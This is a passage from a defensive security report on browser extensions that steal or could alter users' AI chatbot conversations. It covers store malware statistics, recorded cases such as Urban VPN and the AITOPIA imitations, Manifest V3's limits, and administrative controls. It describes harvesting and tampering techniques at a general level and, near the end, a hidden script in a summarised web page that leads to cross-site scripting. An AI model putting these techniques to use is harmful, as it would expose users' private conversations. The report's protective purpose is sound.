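### The Chrome store since 2020

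*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) uses data from Chrome-Stats, a service that has copied the store's listings daily since July 2020 and keeps the records of extensions that disappear. In the data up to May 2023, the paper counts 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware and 15,404 for breaking its policies. It compares these, along with 184 extensions with known vulnerabilities, with 226,762 that had no known problem.

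The dangerous extensions had 346 million users in total, including 280 million for extensions with malware. These figures count installations rather than people, because the researchers could not tell whether the same person had installed several of the extensions. Extensions with malware had 27,000 users on average, but only a quarter had more than 5,000, because a few very popular ones account for much of the total.

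Malware stayed in the store for 380 days on average, measured from the extension's last update to its removal. One extension, TeleApp, lasted eight and a half years. The hostile code may have been there before the last update, so the true average is probably longer. Jagpal and colleagues reported 25 minutes, but the two studies observed different malware. Hsu and colleagues relied on a service that visits the store once a day and misses most extensions removed within an hour of appearing, so they mainly saw those that had got past Google's first checks. Star ratings didn't help users avoid malicious extensions, since those with any ratings had a median score of 4.997 out of 5, against 5 for the harmless ones.

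At about the same time, three members of Chrome's security team wrote that less than one percent of all installs from the store in 2024 "were found to include malware", as quoted in Vumetric's *Risk of installing dodgy extensions from Chrome store way worse* (2024). Both figures may be right, since Google gave a share of installs over part of one year, while Hsu and colleagues gave a total over almost three years. Google's share also leaves out malware that nobody had found yet, which could be a large part of all the malware installed, given a detection delay of more than a year.

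Newer studies suggest that the official removal figures are incomplete. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) examined 216,299 removals from Chrome's store. Google had labelled 6,382 of them as malware but gave no reason for 72%, so nobody outside Google can tell whether the company removed those extensions or their developers withdrew them. The study also found 104 extensions that had returned to the store after being removed for malware.

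Chaudhry and colleagues compared Chrome's store with the one for Microsoft's Edge browser, where many developers publish the same extension. Eleven malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users, stayed in the Edge store for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome version for malware. In December 2025 the researchers reported seven still available, and Microsoft removed five within a day. An organisation that allows both browsers therefore can't assume that removal from one store protects users of the other.

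Malware that Google missed is hard to find in the store. Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025), in *It's not Easy*, trained programs to recognise malicious extensions from 7,140 known examples and 63,598 presumably harmless ones. The programs were 98% accurate in the laboratory. When run on 35,462 extensions published or updated in 2023, they flagged more than 1,000. The researchers examined about a fifth of these by hand and confirmed 68 as malicious, which together had more than 13 million users.

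According to the researchers, extensions change over time, so a program trained on old ones becomes less reliable. Malicious extensions are also rare, so even a 2% false alarm rate produces about 700 false alarms among 35,000 mostly harmless extensions. The 68 confirmed cases are at least 0.2% of the sample. If the unexamined four-fifths contained malware at the same rate as the examined fifth, the total would be about 340, or nearly 1%, but it may not have.

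Extensions that advertise AI features may be more likely than average to be malicious. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* identifies 154 previously unreported malicious extensions, or 2.8%, among 5,551 released between January and mid-September 2025 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions. Many of these new releases may have had few users, so the 2.8% rate does not apply to an established ad blocker.

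A 2026 test of popular extensions gives a number closer to ordinary use. The group Q Continuum ran Chrome in an isolated environment and inspected its traffic. Among 32,000 of the most popular extensions, 287 (0.9%) sent the user's browsing history to their makers, according to heise online's *Popular Chrome extensions spy on users*. SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data* puts their combined downloads at more than 37 million. The test looked for browsing history, not conversations, so some of the 287 may never touch a chat, and the test might have missed an extension that copied only AI chats.

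The estimate also depends on what counts as "malicious". ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2026) summarises a LayerX report on 82 Chrome extensions, with more than 6.5 million users, whose privacy policies openly state that they share user data. A study that counts only malware would leave these extensions out, although they would matter to a hospital that does not want its staff's chats sold.

### Recorded thefts of AI chats

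The security company Secure Annex calls the theft of AI chats through extensions "prompt poaching". The largest recorded case is Urban VPN Proxy, described in the previous section. It was an ordinary free VPN until version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025, added code that harvested chats. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically, so existing users received the code without doing anything. Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the publisher, including an ad blocker, with over 8 million users in all.

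Besides the conversations, the extensions recorded which AI model the user was talking to. Users could stop this only by uninstalling. The maker, Urban Cyber Security, is affiliated with a data broker called BiScience, and its store listing declared that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses. When Koi published its findings in late 2025, about five months after the update, the extension was still available and still had Google's "Featured" badge, which means Google's staff had reviewed it. Koi's report includes no reply from the maker. *Browser Spy-Ons* (June 2026), by the German security company G DATA, describes the harvesting code in a later release, version 5.10.3.

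Two imitation AI sidebars copied a genuine extension with about a million users, made by the company AITOPIA, and added code to steal chats. According to The Hacker News, one imitation had 600,000 users and a "Featured" badge, and the other had 300,000. They asked for consent to collect anonymous analytics, but sent complete ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations, and the addresses of all open Chrome tabs, to an outside server every 30 minutes.

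When The Hacker News reported on the two sidebars in January 2026, the first had lost its badge, but people could still download both. Five months later, G DATA analysed an extension with the first sidebar's store identifier. It had a new name, Smart Sidebar, and more than 400,000 users, and it was still sending conversations to one of the servers from the original case. Searching a computer for these extensions by identifier is therefore more reliable than searching by name. The published reports do not name the people behind the extensions, who used a website-building service to host the extensions' privacy policies.

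The browser extensions Smart Adblocker (about 80,000 users) and Adblock for Browser (about 10,000) blocked ads but also recorded users' conversations on eight AI platforms. They captured up to 10,000 characters of each prompt and 30,000 of each reply, and noted whether the user had a paid subscription. The installation screen asked for consent to "Enhanced Protection" without mentioning AI. Researchers at MalExt Sentry uncovered the extensions on 13 June 2026, and Notebookcheck's *Malicious ad-blocker extensions caught secretly reading users' AI chats* (2026) reported the case on 30 June.

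*PromptSnatcher Ad Blocker Extensions Steal AI Chats From ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (Cyber Security News, 2026) explains that the operator could add new targets from its own server without releasing an update, and had already added Meta AI this way. Anyone who read the extension's files would therefore have found an incomplete list of targets. The Firefox versions carried a formal declaration that they collected no data. Neither report gives a starting date, so it is unclear how long the recording had lasted, and neither includes a response from the stores or the makers.

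The most recent of these cases is Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, a Chrome extension with about 100,000 users that was marketed as a way to improve prompts. 24 Канал's *Chrome SecondBrain тайно похищает чаты ChatGPT и Copilot* (2026), a 29 July report on a Ukrainian news site, describes a researcher's analysis of its code. The extension copied messages and replies on nine platforms, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies buy for their staff. It did this even if the user never used the prompt tool, and it set the user's consent to "on" each time it started. According to its store listing, it collected no user data. The report doesn't say when the copying began or whether Google or the maker responded.

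Some well-known companies collect chats more openly. Similarweb, which sells website traffic data, began monitoring AI conversations through its extension in May 2025, according to The Hacker News. The extension has a million users. Around the turn of the year, the company rewrote its privacy policy and added a pop-up explaining the collection. StayFocusd, a productivity extension with 600,000 users, also collected prompts. Users who read the terms can at least refuse, but existing users of Similarweb's extension had been exposed for about seven months before the pop-up appeared.

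These cases do not give a rate, because nobody knows how many similar extensions remain undiscovered. In *On the radar*, Nahorney (2026) writes that the security firm Expel handled several dozen incidents in about a month involving extensions that behaved this way, which gives some idea of how often they reach companies. One of the extensions was a third copy of the AITOPIA sidebar, called Talk to ChatGPT. He does not state how many customers Expel monitors, which we would need to know to calculate a rate.

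An extension can also acquire hostile code and never use it. ModHeader, the header-editing tool, had more than 1.6 million installations on Chrome and Edge. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Stripe OLT found hidden code for collecting browsing history in the official version. The code was switched off and there was no evidence that data had left anyone's computer, but Google and Microsoft removed the extension from their stores, a firmer response than in most of the chat cases.

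### Looking for cases of tampering

The recorded thefts all involved harvesting chats, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have documented an extension in real use that altered one. The known examples of tampering come from laboratory work, such as the clipboard swap by Ryu and colleagues, and from demonstrations by security companies.

The nearest real cases are extensions that sit between the user and the assistant. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* lists several search tools with names such as "Perplexity search" and "Claude search", and in the Perplexity case the question reached the real service unchanged. G DATA describes another extension, an AI assistant now called Chat AI, which has more than 70,000 users and a "Featured" badge. Its chat window is a web page loaded from a remote, newly registered address. Whoever controls that address could alter what a user asks or reads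 there without updating the extension, but G DATA reports no sign that anyone has done so.

The lack of documented tampering is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Researchers usually find hostile extensions by looking for data that leaves the computer. Koi scanned for extensions that could read conversations and send them out, and Q Continuum inspected network traffic. An extension that swapped one software library for another in a coding answer might send nothing, and the victim might not notice, as most participants in Ryu and colleagues' small study did not.

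There are also reasons to think that tampering really is rarer than theft. Stolen conversations can be sold in bulk, and copying them causes no visible fault to alert the user. An altered answer has to fit its context, and the attacker profits only if the user acts on it. Ryu and colleagues argue that their attack would still be feasible on a large scale. They point to a campaign that put hostile code into extensions with at least 3.2 million users, and to a breach that put it into the Cyberhaven extension and others, with 2.6 million. Their own extension needed less sensitive permissions than those did. This evidence shows that attackers could reach enough people, but not that they would find tampering worthwhile. The history of ad injection suggests that some might, since inserting paid recommendations into AI answers would be the same kind of business.

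A cautious auditor would treat harvesting by extensions as an established risk, and tampering as a possible one that current detection methods would probably miss. An extension with access to the page can usually do either, so the chance of having a hostile extension is a reasonable starting point for estimating both risks.

### A worked estimate

*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* reports that a typical user has 8 to 12 extensions. Suppose a user has 8, and each has a 0.5% chance of turning hostile within a year. The 0.5% is an assumption to illustrate the arithmetic.

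If each of 8 extensions has a 0.5% chance of turning hostile in a year, and the extensions are independent of one another, the chance that all 8 stay clean is 0.995⁸, or about 0.961. The chance that at least one turns hostile is therefore about 3.9%. For an organisation whose staff use 300 different extensions, the chance that all of them stay clean is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 0.22, so the chance that at least one turns hostile is about 78%. In general, with *n* extensions that each have a yearly chance *p* of turning hostile, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

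| Assumed yearly chance per extension | At least one hostile, user with 8 | At least one hostile, organisation with 300 | Average number turning hostile in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 26% | 0.3 |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 78% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 95% | 3 |
| 2% | 14.9% | 99.8% | 6 |

Extensions do not turn hostile entirely independently, because a single business decision can turn many at once. Urban VPN's publisher had the same harvesting code in eight listings, and BiScience offers other developers a ready-made component for collecting data. Such shared decisions make the chance of at least one bad event in a year lower than the table shows, but each event involves more extensions. If all 300 always turned together, the chance would be 0.5%, and in that event the organisation would have 300 hostile extensions. The average in the last column is 1.5 either way, so it is a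 better basis for planning than the 78%.

The organisation also needs to know how many people have each extension. If 5,000 employees have 8 extensions each, that makes 40,000 installations. At 0.5%, an average of 200 of them would turn hostile in a year. Those might be 200 copies of one popular tool or single copies of many obscure ones.

The estimate should count only extensions that have access to the assistant's site. If only 4 of the user's 8 extensions have access, the chance falls to about 2%. The calculation also assumes that all the extensions are clean at the start of the year, which understates the chance. If a user's 8 extensions resembled the popular ones in Q Continuum's test, there would already be about a 7% chance that at least one was sending out browsing history.

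No published study gives the real yearly rate. Hsu and colleagues counted removals amounting to between 2% and 3% of the store's extensions a year, but many of those extensions were hostile from the beginning and had few users, and a single developer accounted for 1,041 of them. Rosenzweig and colleagues confirmed 68 cases, or 0.2% of the extensions they scanned, but they examined only part of what they had flagged. An assumption of 0.5% lies between the two figures, so it is plausible but unconfirmed.

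An organisation could get a better rate from its own records. It would need to list every extension on its computers regularly for at least a year, recording each one's identifier, version, number of installations and the sites it can access. It would also have to decide beforehand whether a disclosed collector such as Similarweb counts as hostile. The yearly rate would then be the number of extensions that turned hostile divided by the number it had followed.

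Hostile code may be more likely than the store-wide studies suggest. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) cites a 2021 analysis by the network security company Cato, which classed 87 of the 551 Chrome extensions on its customers' networks as malicious. That share, almost 16%, is high enough that Cato may have used a broad definition of "malicious". It also covers all the extensions that were malicious at the time of the analysis, not just those that became malicious within a year.

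Even if an organisation followed 300 extensions for a year and none turned hostile, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% a year, at the 95% confidence level. That is twice the rate assumed in the example. This limit holds only if the organisation would have noticed every extension that turned hostile.

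## Deciding what Manifest V3 and extension management prevent

The estimate in the previous section assumes that an extension with access to the assistant's site can do whatever its developer wants there. Google has spent eight years rewriting the rules for Chrome extensions, partly to prevent abuse, and in August 2026 it removed from its store the last extensions that followed the old rules. Most of the new rules make no difference to an AI chat, because an extension can still read and rewrite any page it has access to. Administrators and users have more effective options, the best of which is to keep all extensions off the assistant's site.

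### What Manifest V3 changed

Under the previous rules, Manifest V2, Chrome reported each network request to an extension through an interface called webRequest. If the extension used the "blocking" form of this interface, Chrome waited while the extension's code decided whether to allow the request, cancel it, redirect it or change its headers. Most ad blockers worked this way.

Manifest V3 stops ordinary extensions from using the blocking form of webRequest. They can instead use declarativeNetRequest rules, which the browser applies without running the extension's code. Extensions can still use webRequest to watch requests, according to Google's developer guide *Replace blocking web request listeners*. With the right permissions, an extension can read the data a page sends, so it can still copy a prompt as it leaves the browser.

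Manifest V3 also bans remotely hosted code. Under the old rules, an extension could download a script from its maker's server and run it, so people's computers could run code that Google's reviewers had not checked. A Manifest V3 extension has to contain all its code when the developer submits it. It can't use eval, a function that runs text as code, because that would be an easy way around the ban.

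Manifest V2 extensions could keep a hidden page running for as long as the browser was open. Manifest V3 replaces this page with a service worker, a script that the browser starts in response to events such as a new tab opening and stops after a period of inactivity. In its list of known issues, Google rules out permanent workers but allows an extension's normal activity to keep a worker running longer. The change hardly affects a harvesting extension, because its content script runs for as long as the assistant's page is open and can restart the worker by sending it a message.

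Finally, Manifest V3 lists the sites an extension wants to act on separately from its other permissions, and Google promised users more control over that list. Users can limit an extension to certain sites or let it run only when they click on it, but Chrome has had this setting since 2018, and it also worked for Manifest V2 extensions. When someone installs a Manifest V3 extension, Chrome still grants it access to every site it requires, and the user has to find the setting to remove any.

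### From the proposal to the end of Manifest V2

Google announced the first changes in October 2018 and later planned to end support for Manifest V2 in January 2023. Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024), in *Manifest V3 Unveiled*, found that fewer than 5% of extensions had moved to the new version when Google paused the plan. In November 2023, Google announced in *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3* that it had addressed developers' concerns and would resume the transition. By early 2024, nine out of ten new extensions used Manifest V3. Most of the dates below come from Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*.

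| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Google announces the first changes |
| December 2020 | Google releases Manifest V3 in a test version of Chrome |
| January 2022 | The Chrome Web Store stops accepting new public Manifest V2 extensions |
| June 2024 | Chrome's test versions start warning users; Manifest V2 extensions lose the "Featured" badge |
| October 2024 | Chrome starts switching off Manifest V2 extensions for ordinary users |
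| March 2025 | Chrome has switched them off for everyone, but users can switch them back on |
| July 2025 | Users can no longer switch them back on |
| August 2026 | The store removes all remaining Manifest V2 extensions |

Some people kept their old extensions running after July 2025 by changing hidden settings. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome users are losing their best ad-blocker*, reported in June that Google had begun to remove these settings. Tsai (2026), in *Dropping Manifest V2 Extensions*, quotes a report on the news site Neowin that the last of them would disappear in Chromium 151.

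Other browsers are on different schedules. Microsoft (2026) began phasing out Manifest V2 in its Edge browser in August and aims to finish for consumers by the end of the year. Computers managed by organisations will follow in early 2027, so a company that uses Edge may still be running Manifest V2 extensions in December 2026. Microsoft counts only 58 Manifest V2 extensions with meaningful use in its store, and all but three already have a Manifest V3 version. Firefox supports both versions. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes in its history of ad blocking that people who want to escape the new limits now have to switch browsers.

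### Google's case and its critics

Google explained its reasons in Chromium Blog's *Web Request and Declarative Net Request* (2019). With webRequest, Chrome sends the extension all the data in a request, which may include personal photos and emails that a malicious developer can abuse. Google wrote that 42% of malicious extensions since January 2018 had used the interface. It also argued that the blocking form slows the browser even if the extension's own code is fast, mostly because Chrome has to keep the extension's process running and pass data back and forth.

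Critics asked why Google couldn't keep both interfaces and let developers choose. Google answered that when developers can choose between capability and security, "the vast majority of developers choose capability". It kept the blocking form for extensions that an organisation's administrator installs, because companies may have built their software around it.

The 42% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers all use of webRequest, including by extensions that only watched traffic, which Manifest V3 still allows. Pantelaios and Kapravelos tested 517 malicious Manifest V2 extensions and found that 85 (16%) used webRequest, but only 35 (7%) used the permission for blocking. The two samples differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the second sample suggests that few malicious extensions needed the blocking ability that Google removed.

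The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, has been the most persistent critic of Manifest V3. It makes the tracker blocker Privacy Badger, so it has a stake in the outcome, as does Google, which makes most of its money from advertising. EFF (2019) responded to the DataSpii scandal, in which browser extensions had leaked the browsing histories of as many as four million people. Google had told reporters that its planned changes would mitigate or prevent this kind of behaviour.

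EFF replied that they would not. Extensions could still watch network requests, content scripts would work as before, and users could still give an extension access to every site. Only the ban on remote code addressed the problem, and Google could have introduced that without the other changes. EFF wanted Google to enforce its existing store policies, and pointed out that Reddit users had accused one of the DataSpii extensions, HoverZoom, at least six years earlier.

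In statements collected by EFF (2021), ad-blocker developers worried more about losing flexibility. Andrey Meshkov of AdGuard predicted that some extensions would "literally cease to exist", and Giorgio Maone, who wrote the script blocker NoScript, called Manifest V3 "the worst offender by a long shot" among the interface changes he had seen in 16 years. The article also quotes Firefox's add-on operations manager, who said that malicious add-ons mostly want to collect data and don't need the blocking form to do it.

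A longer EFF (2021) article from the same month sets out the technical objection. Advertisers keep changing their methods, and a blocker that runs its own code can respond to any new trick, while one that relies on declarativeNetRequest can respond only if Google has already provided a suitable type of rule. EFF proposed keeping both interfaces and giving extra review to extensions that use webRequest. This is a fair answer to Google's worry about developers' choices, although it depends on a review process that EFF considers poor.

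Mozilla, which makes Firefox, kept both interfaces. According to EFF, Mozilla at first described this as temporary, until something better came along. A Mozilla engineer also proposed a compromise between permanent background pages and service workers. An Apple representative supported it, but Google refused.

Mozilla's choice gives extensions another way to tamper with an assistant's reply. Firefox's webRequest includes a function that lets an extension rewrite the content of a response before the page receives it, so the extension can change the reply without touching the page. Chrome's webRequest has never had this function. The practical difference is modest, since a content script in Chrome can get the same result by other means.

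Google responded to some of the criticism by raising the limits on the number of rules and allowing extensions to add rules while running. By November 2023, Meshkov was "very hopeful" that ad blockers would remain effective.

### What happened to ad blockers

Ad blockers are one of the few defences users have against third-party scripts, so whether they still work matters for AI chats as well as for advertising. Many of the trackers that received conversation titles or prompts in the studies by Jazlan and colleagues and by Bekos and colleagues belong to companies that ad blockers routinely block.

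*Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared the Manifest V2 and V3 versions of four popular ad blockers, Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin. The researchers opened the home pages of 114 websites in Chrome in parallel, with each blocker and with none, and counted the ads and trackers, repeating the test ten times. The two versions differed on average by 0.04 blocked ads and 1.6 blocked trackers per site, and neither difference was statistically significant. The new version of Stands blocked about six more trackers than the old one. The only visible drawback was that the new versions more often left empty boxes where ads had been.

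The test excluded websites that try to defeat ad blockers, where EFF's argument about flexibility matters most. The researchers also used default settings and tested only home pages. Their results show that the new versions work well on ordinary sites, but provide little evidence of how blockers will cope when advertisers change tactics. *Agentic AI* cites a finding that about 90% of the blocking rules in EasyList, a widely used filter list, did nothing in typical browsing, which may help explain why limits on the number of rules did little harm.

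Critics of declarativeNetRequest tend to overlook that an ad blocker relying only on this interface can block requests on a site without permission to read it, so it couldn't copy a conversation even if its developer wanted to. Smart Adblocker, one of the two ad blockers that recorded AI chats until 2026, had permission to read sites. Without that permission, a blocker can't run the content script needed to remove the empty boxes that blocked ads leave behind, but many people would accept the boxes in exchange for a blocker that can't read their chats.

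### Hostile extensions under the new rules

Pantelaios and Kapravelos used their 517 malicious extensions to test how much harm Manifest V3 prevents. They wrote a program that converted the extensions to the new format, ran each one in a browser and counted it as working if it tried to contact an address known to be malicious. After the conversion, 154 (30%) still worked. The researchers then made a small change that let the extensions insert a script from an outside server into the web page, so that the remote code ran in the page instead of in the extension. With this change, 290 (56%) worked.

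The other 227 extensions don't show that Manifest V3 is effective against malware. The conversion program couldn't handle some extensions that relied heavily on the old background page, and would have broken honest extensions in the same way. A criminal with a profitable extension would finish the conversion by hand. The paper's best-known figure, that Manifest V3 removes 87.8% of the functions linked to malicious behaviour, is also misleading, because in the paper's own results 87.8% is the share of the malicious extensions that used eval.

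Dark Reading's *Google's Souped-up Chrome Store Review Process Foiled by Data-Stealer* (2023) reports that a University of Wisconsin–Madison team submitted a new extension that could steal passwords from web pages, and that it complied with Manifest V3 and passed Google's review. Dark Reading's *Malicious Chrome Extensions Skate Past Google's Updated Security* describes similar demonstrations by SquareX, which sells browser security software and so benefits from such findings.

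Neither version of the rules prevents the basic techniques for interfering with AI chats. The table shows how each change affects four of them. "No effect" means the technique works as well as it did under Manifest V2.

| Change in Manifest V3 | Reading the prompt box | Replacing the page's network functions | Altering replies | Turning hostile by update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules instead of blocking webRequest | No effect | No effect | No effect in Chrome | No effect |
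| All code in the package, no eval | No effect if the package contains the script | No effect if the package contains the script | No effect if the package contains the script | New code needs a store update, but new settings from a server do not |
| Service workers | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Users can limit site access | Prevents it where the user has withheld access | Prevents it where the user has withheld access | Prevents it where the user has withheld access | Prevents harm on sites where the user has withheld access |

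Google has made the second technique easier in one respect. In 2021, EFF complained that Manifest V3 had no working way to inject a script into a page's main world before the page's own code ran, which privacy extensions need to do. Chrome now supports this, and an extension can also use it to replace the page's fetch function.

The ban on remote code is the only change that makes it harder for an extension to turn hostile, but it doesn't cover remote data. The operator of the chat-stealing ad blockers could still use its own server to add targets, and whoever controls the web page behind Chat AI's window could still change that page.

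### Which version the chat-stealing extensions used

Almost all of the recorded chat thefts in Chrome happened under Manifest V3. All the AI-themed extensions examined in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* first appeared in the store in 2025, three years after the store stopped accepting new Manifest V2 extensions, so the 154 malicious ones must have used Manifest V3. Urban VPN and the larger of the two AITOPIA imitations had "Featured" badges in late 2025, after Google had begun withdrawing the badge from Manifest V2 extensions in June 2024. SecondBrain and the ad blockers were still recording chats in summer 2026, about a year after Chrome stopped running Manifest V2 extensions for ordinary users.

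This reasoning applies only to Chrome. The Edge or Firefox versions of these extensions may have used Manifest V2, because both browsers still accepted it at the time.

Ryu and colleagues' clipboard attack also requires no capability that Manifest V3 removed. An auditor should therefore not rate an extension as safer for using Manifest V3, which every extension in the Chrome store now uses.

### Store review and badges

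If the browser's rules permit an extension to steal chats, users depend largely on Google's reviewers to catch it, before or after publication. Since version 117, Chrome has disabled installed extensions that Google labels as malware, so removing one for that reason also protects people who already have it.

Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, followed the store from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected 366,617 extensions. By the end, 52% of them were gone from the store, and Google had taken down 79% of those. The researchers also found 17,021 extensions still available that closely resembled ones Google had already removed. They classed 86% of these as republished copies and found that 11% came from publishers who had previously had an extension taken down, although Google's policies call for suspending repeat offenders. Google took months or even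 years to remove extensions that broke its rules.

Resemblance doesn't prove that an extension is harmful, and most of the largest groups were extensions that replace the new tab page, which are often closer to spam than to malware. The researchers checked 180 cases by hand and reported them to Google. Their findings suggest that Google doesn't reliably recognise something it has already rejected. A previously unseen chat-stealing extension would presumably be harder to catch.

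Antivirus software is a weak second check. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, and another 3% had a record but no detections.

Review also has to catch extensions that start out harmless. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* describes DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant, an imitation of the Chinese AI company's service. Its first two versions contained nothing malicious. In version 3.0.1, the developer added the address of a server controlled by the attacker and scrambled the 8,000-line background script again, so a comparison of the two versions showed thousands of meaningless differences. A related extension by the same attacker stayed in the store for about three months.

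Dunk (2024), in *PSA*, announced that developers could skip review for eligible changes to declarativeNetRequest rules. The exemption covers rules that block or allow requests or upgrade them to an encrypted connection, but not rules that redirect requests or change headers. It helps ad blockers keep up with advertisers and carries little risk for AI chats, since the worst a bad rule could do is break the page.

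The chat-stealing cases showed that a "Featured" badge and a developer's own declaration about data collection are weak reasons to trust an extension. An update can add hostile code after Google's staff have checked the extension for the badge.

### Blocking extensions on the assistant's site

An organisation that manages its employees' browsers doesn't have to rely on Google's judgement. Chrome's policy for extension settings lets an administrator name sites where extensions can't insert scripts, read cookies or change requests, whatever permissions they have. Edge has the same policy, and Firefox lets administrators keep content scripts off named domains. Employees can still use their extensions everywhere else.

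Blocking extensions from the assistant's site protects an AI chat more than any other control in this section. At the 0.5% yearly rate assumed earlier, an organisation with 300 extensions has a 78% chance that at least one will turn hostile within a year. If the administrator blocks all of them from the site except a password manager, the chance that a hostile extension can access the chats falls to 0.5%. With five exceptions, it is about 2.5%.

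The main drawback is that useful extensions stop working on the site. Grammar checkers and prompt managers are easy to give up, but some employees need extensions that enlarge text, change colours or read a page aloud. The administrator can exempt these by their identifiers. If the company has installed a security extension to monitor what staff send to AI services, that extension would need an exemption too, and would then have the same access to every conversation as a harvesting extension.

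The block can fail in several ways:

- The list may be incomplete. Employees start using new assistants, and providers change their addresses, as OpenAI did when it moved ChatGPT to chatgpt.com.
- Some assistants sit inside other services. To protect Gemini in Gmail, the administrator would have to keep extensions out of Gmail itself, which would cause many more complaints.
- An extension that replaces the address bar's search engine can collect questions before the user reaches the assistant's site.
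- The policy has no effect on third-party scripts, on other programs on the computer, or on an employee who uses a personal laptop.

An administrator can check the block with a harmless test extension that turns the background of every page yellow. If the assistant's page turns yellow, the policy isn't working. Chrome's chrome://policy page lists the policies in force on a computer, but the test shows whether they have the intended effect.

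### Allowlists and permission rules

Administrators can also control which extensions people install. The strictest approach is an allowlist, which blocks every extension that isn't on it. This reduces the number of extensions that could become malicious. If an organisation cut its 300 extensions to 20, the chance that at least one would become malicious within a year, at the same assumed rate, would fall from 78% to about 9.5%. An allowlist also stops employees from installing imitations, because it lists extensions by identifier and an imitation has a different one.

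The main drawback is the staff time needed to assess each request, and a slow process encourages people to use a different browser or their own computer. Approvals also go out of date. An administrator who checked Urban VPN carefully in June 2025 would have found nothing wrong, but the July update added the harvesting code under the same identifier. Reviewing approved extensions every few months would reduce this problem, especially if the reviewer compares each extension's behaviour with that of its previous version.

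An easier measure is to block extensions that ask for particular permissions. The debugger permission is a good candidate, because few employees outside software development need it. But such a rule doesn't block extensions that declare only a content script, as LayerX's test extension probably did.

*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* points out that permissions are still useful if someone hijacks an honest extension, because the attacker gets only the permissions the extension already has. An attacker who controls the developer's store account can try to add more, but Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts any serious new permission. Narrow permissions therefore keep a hijacked calendar tool out of the assistant's page. They don't protect against a hijacked prompt-improvement extension, which already had access to that page.

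### What an individual user can do

People without an administrator can get much of the same protection by opening the assistant only in a separate browser profile. Each profile in Chrome, Edge or Firefox has its own extensions, cookies and logins, so a new profile keeps extensions out of the channel as long as the user installs none in it and doesn't sync them from another profile.

Using a separate clean profile is somewhat inconvenient. The user has to switch windows to ask a question, and links from other programs may open in the wrong profile. The protection is also easy to lose, because installing one useful extension in the clean profile brings back the original risk. For occasional sensitive questions, a private window may be enough, since Chrome keeps extensions out of private windows unless the user has allowed them, but the user has to log in each time.

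Users who want to keep a single profile can restrict each extension's access in its settings. Chrome lets them allow access on all the sites the extension asks for, on a list of chosen sites, or only when they click on the extension. The menu behind the puzzle-piece button shows which extensions can read the current site, so users can quickly check it while the assistant's page is open.

The on-click setting works well for tools that people use occasionally, such as a colour picker or a translator. It is less suitable for password managers and ad blockers, which have to act automatically. The setting also protects a chat less than a news article, because after a click the extension keeps its access until the user leaves the site or closes the tab, and people often leave a chat open all day. One click to correct the grammar of a single prompt can therefore expose everything the user types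 there afterwards, along with any older conversations they open.

### Delaying updates

Chrome updates extensions automatically, so an organisation might want to hold updates back until somebody has checked them. Ordinary users can't do this for extensions from the store, but an administrator can, by distributing an approved copy from the organisation's own server and replacing it when a new version passes inspection.

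Delaying updates helps only if someone discovers the hostile code before the delay ends. When attackers hijacked the Cyberhaven extension in December 2024, the hostile version was available for about a day, so an organisation that waited a week would have escaped it. Even a month's delay would not have helped with Urban VPN, whose harvesting code went unreported for about five months. Hsu and colleagues found that malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days, which suggests that many hostile updates would outlast any delay an organisation could tolerate.

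Delaying updates also leaves an extension with a security flaw open to attack until the organisation distributes the corrected version, and a blocker with old code may stop working on some sites. For most organisations, the extra work of reviewing updates is probably worthwhile only for the few extensions that they have exempted from the block on the assistant's site. The reviewer then has few updates to read and can concentrate on new server addresses and on code that reads or changes the page.

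## What an assistant's website can do to protect its own page

OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers write the assistant's page, decide which companies' scripts to load into it, and run the server that receives the prompts, so they can do a lot about third-party scripts. They have less control over extensions, because they can't choose which ones their customers install and because extensions have more power than the page. Their best measures against extensions therefore run outside the page.

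### Keeping other scripts out

A chat page has to turn the model's output into formatted text, and hostile code can get in at that point through cross-site scripting. Suppose the programmer asks the assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden script. If the assistant repeats the script in its reply and the site inserts the reply into the DOM carelessly, the browser may run the script with the site's origin.

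A strict Content Security Policy makes the browser refuse scripts that the site hasn't approved. The policy can also list the servers the page may contact, which makes it harder for a script that gets in anyway to send the conversation elsewhere. Trusted Types, an addition to the policy, guards against careless insertion of text into the page. Some browser functions turn text into live parts of a page, and Trusted Types makes the browser block text from reaching them unless it has passed through a cleaning function chosen by the site.

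These policies do not limit how an approved script uses the DOM, so a site that approves a session-replay service such as Microsoft Clarity also lets it read the chat. The site's best protection is to load fewer outside scripts on pages that show conversations. If it wants to keep some, it can put the chat in a frame with its own origin, where scripts in the surrounding page can't read it. It also has to keep conversation text out of page titles and out of the URLs it sends to other companies.

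None of this was meant to stop extensions. W3C's *CSP does not protect against malicious extensions* (2012) records that members of the organisation, which sets web standards, discussed whether Content Security Policy (CSP) should do so and decided that the question was out of scope. They reasoned that a user's right to install any extension, even a malicious one, outweighs a site owner's wish to keep the site unmodified, and that any protection users need from extensions should come from the browser or the operating system.

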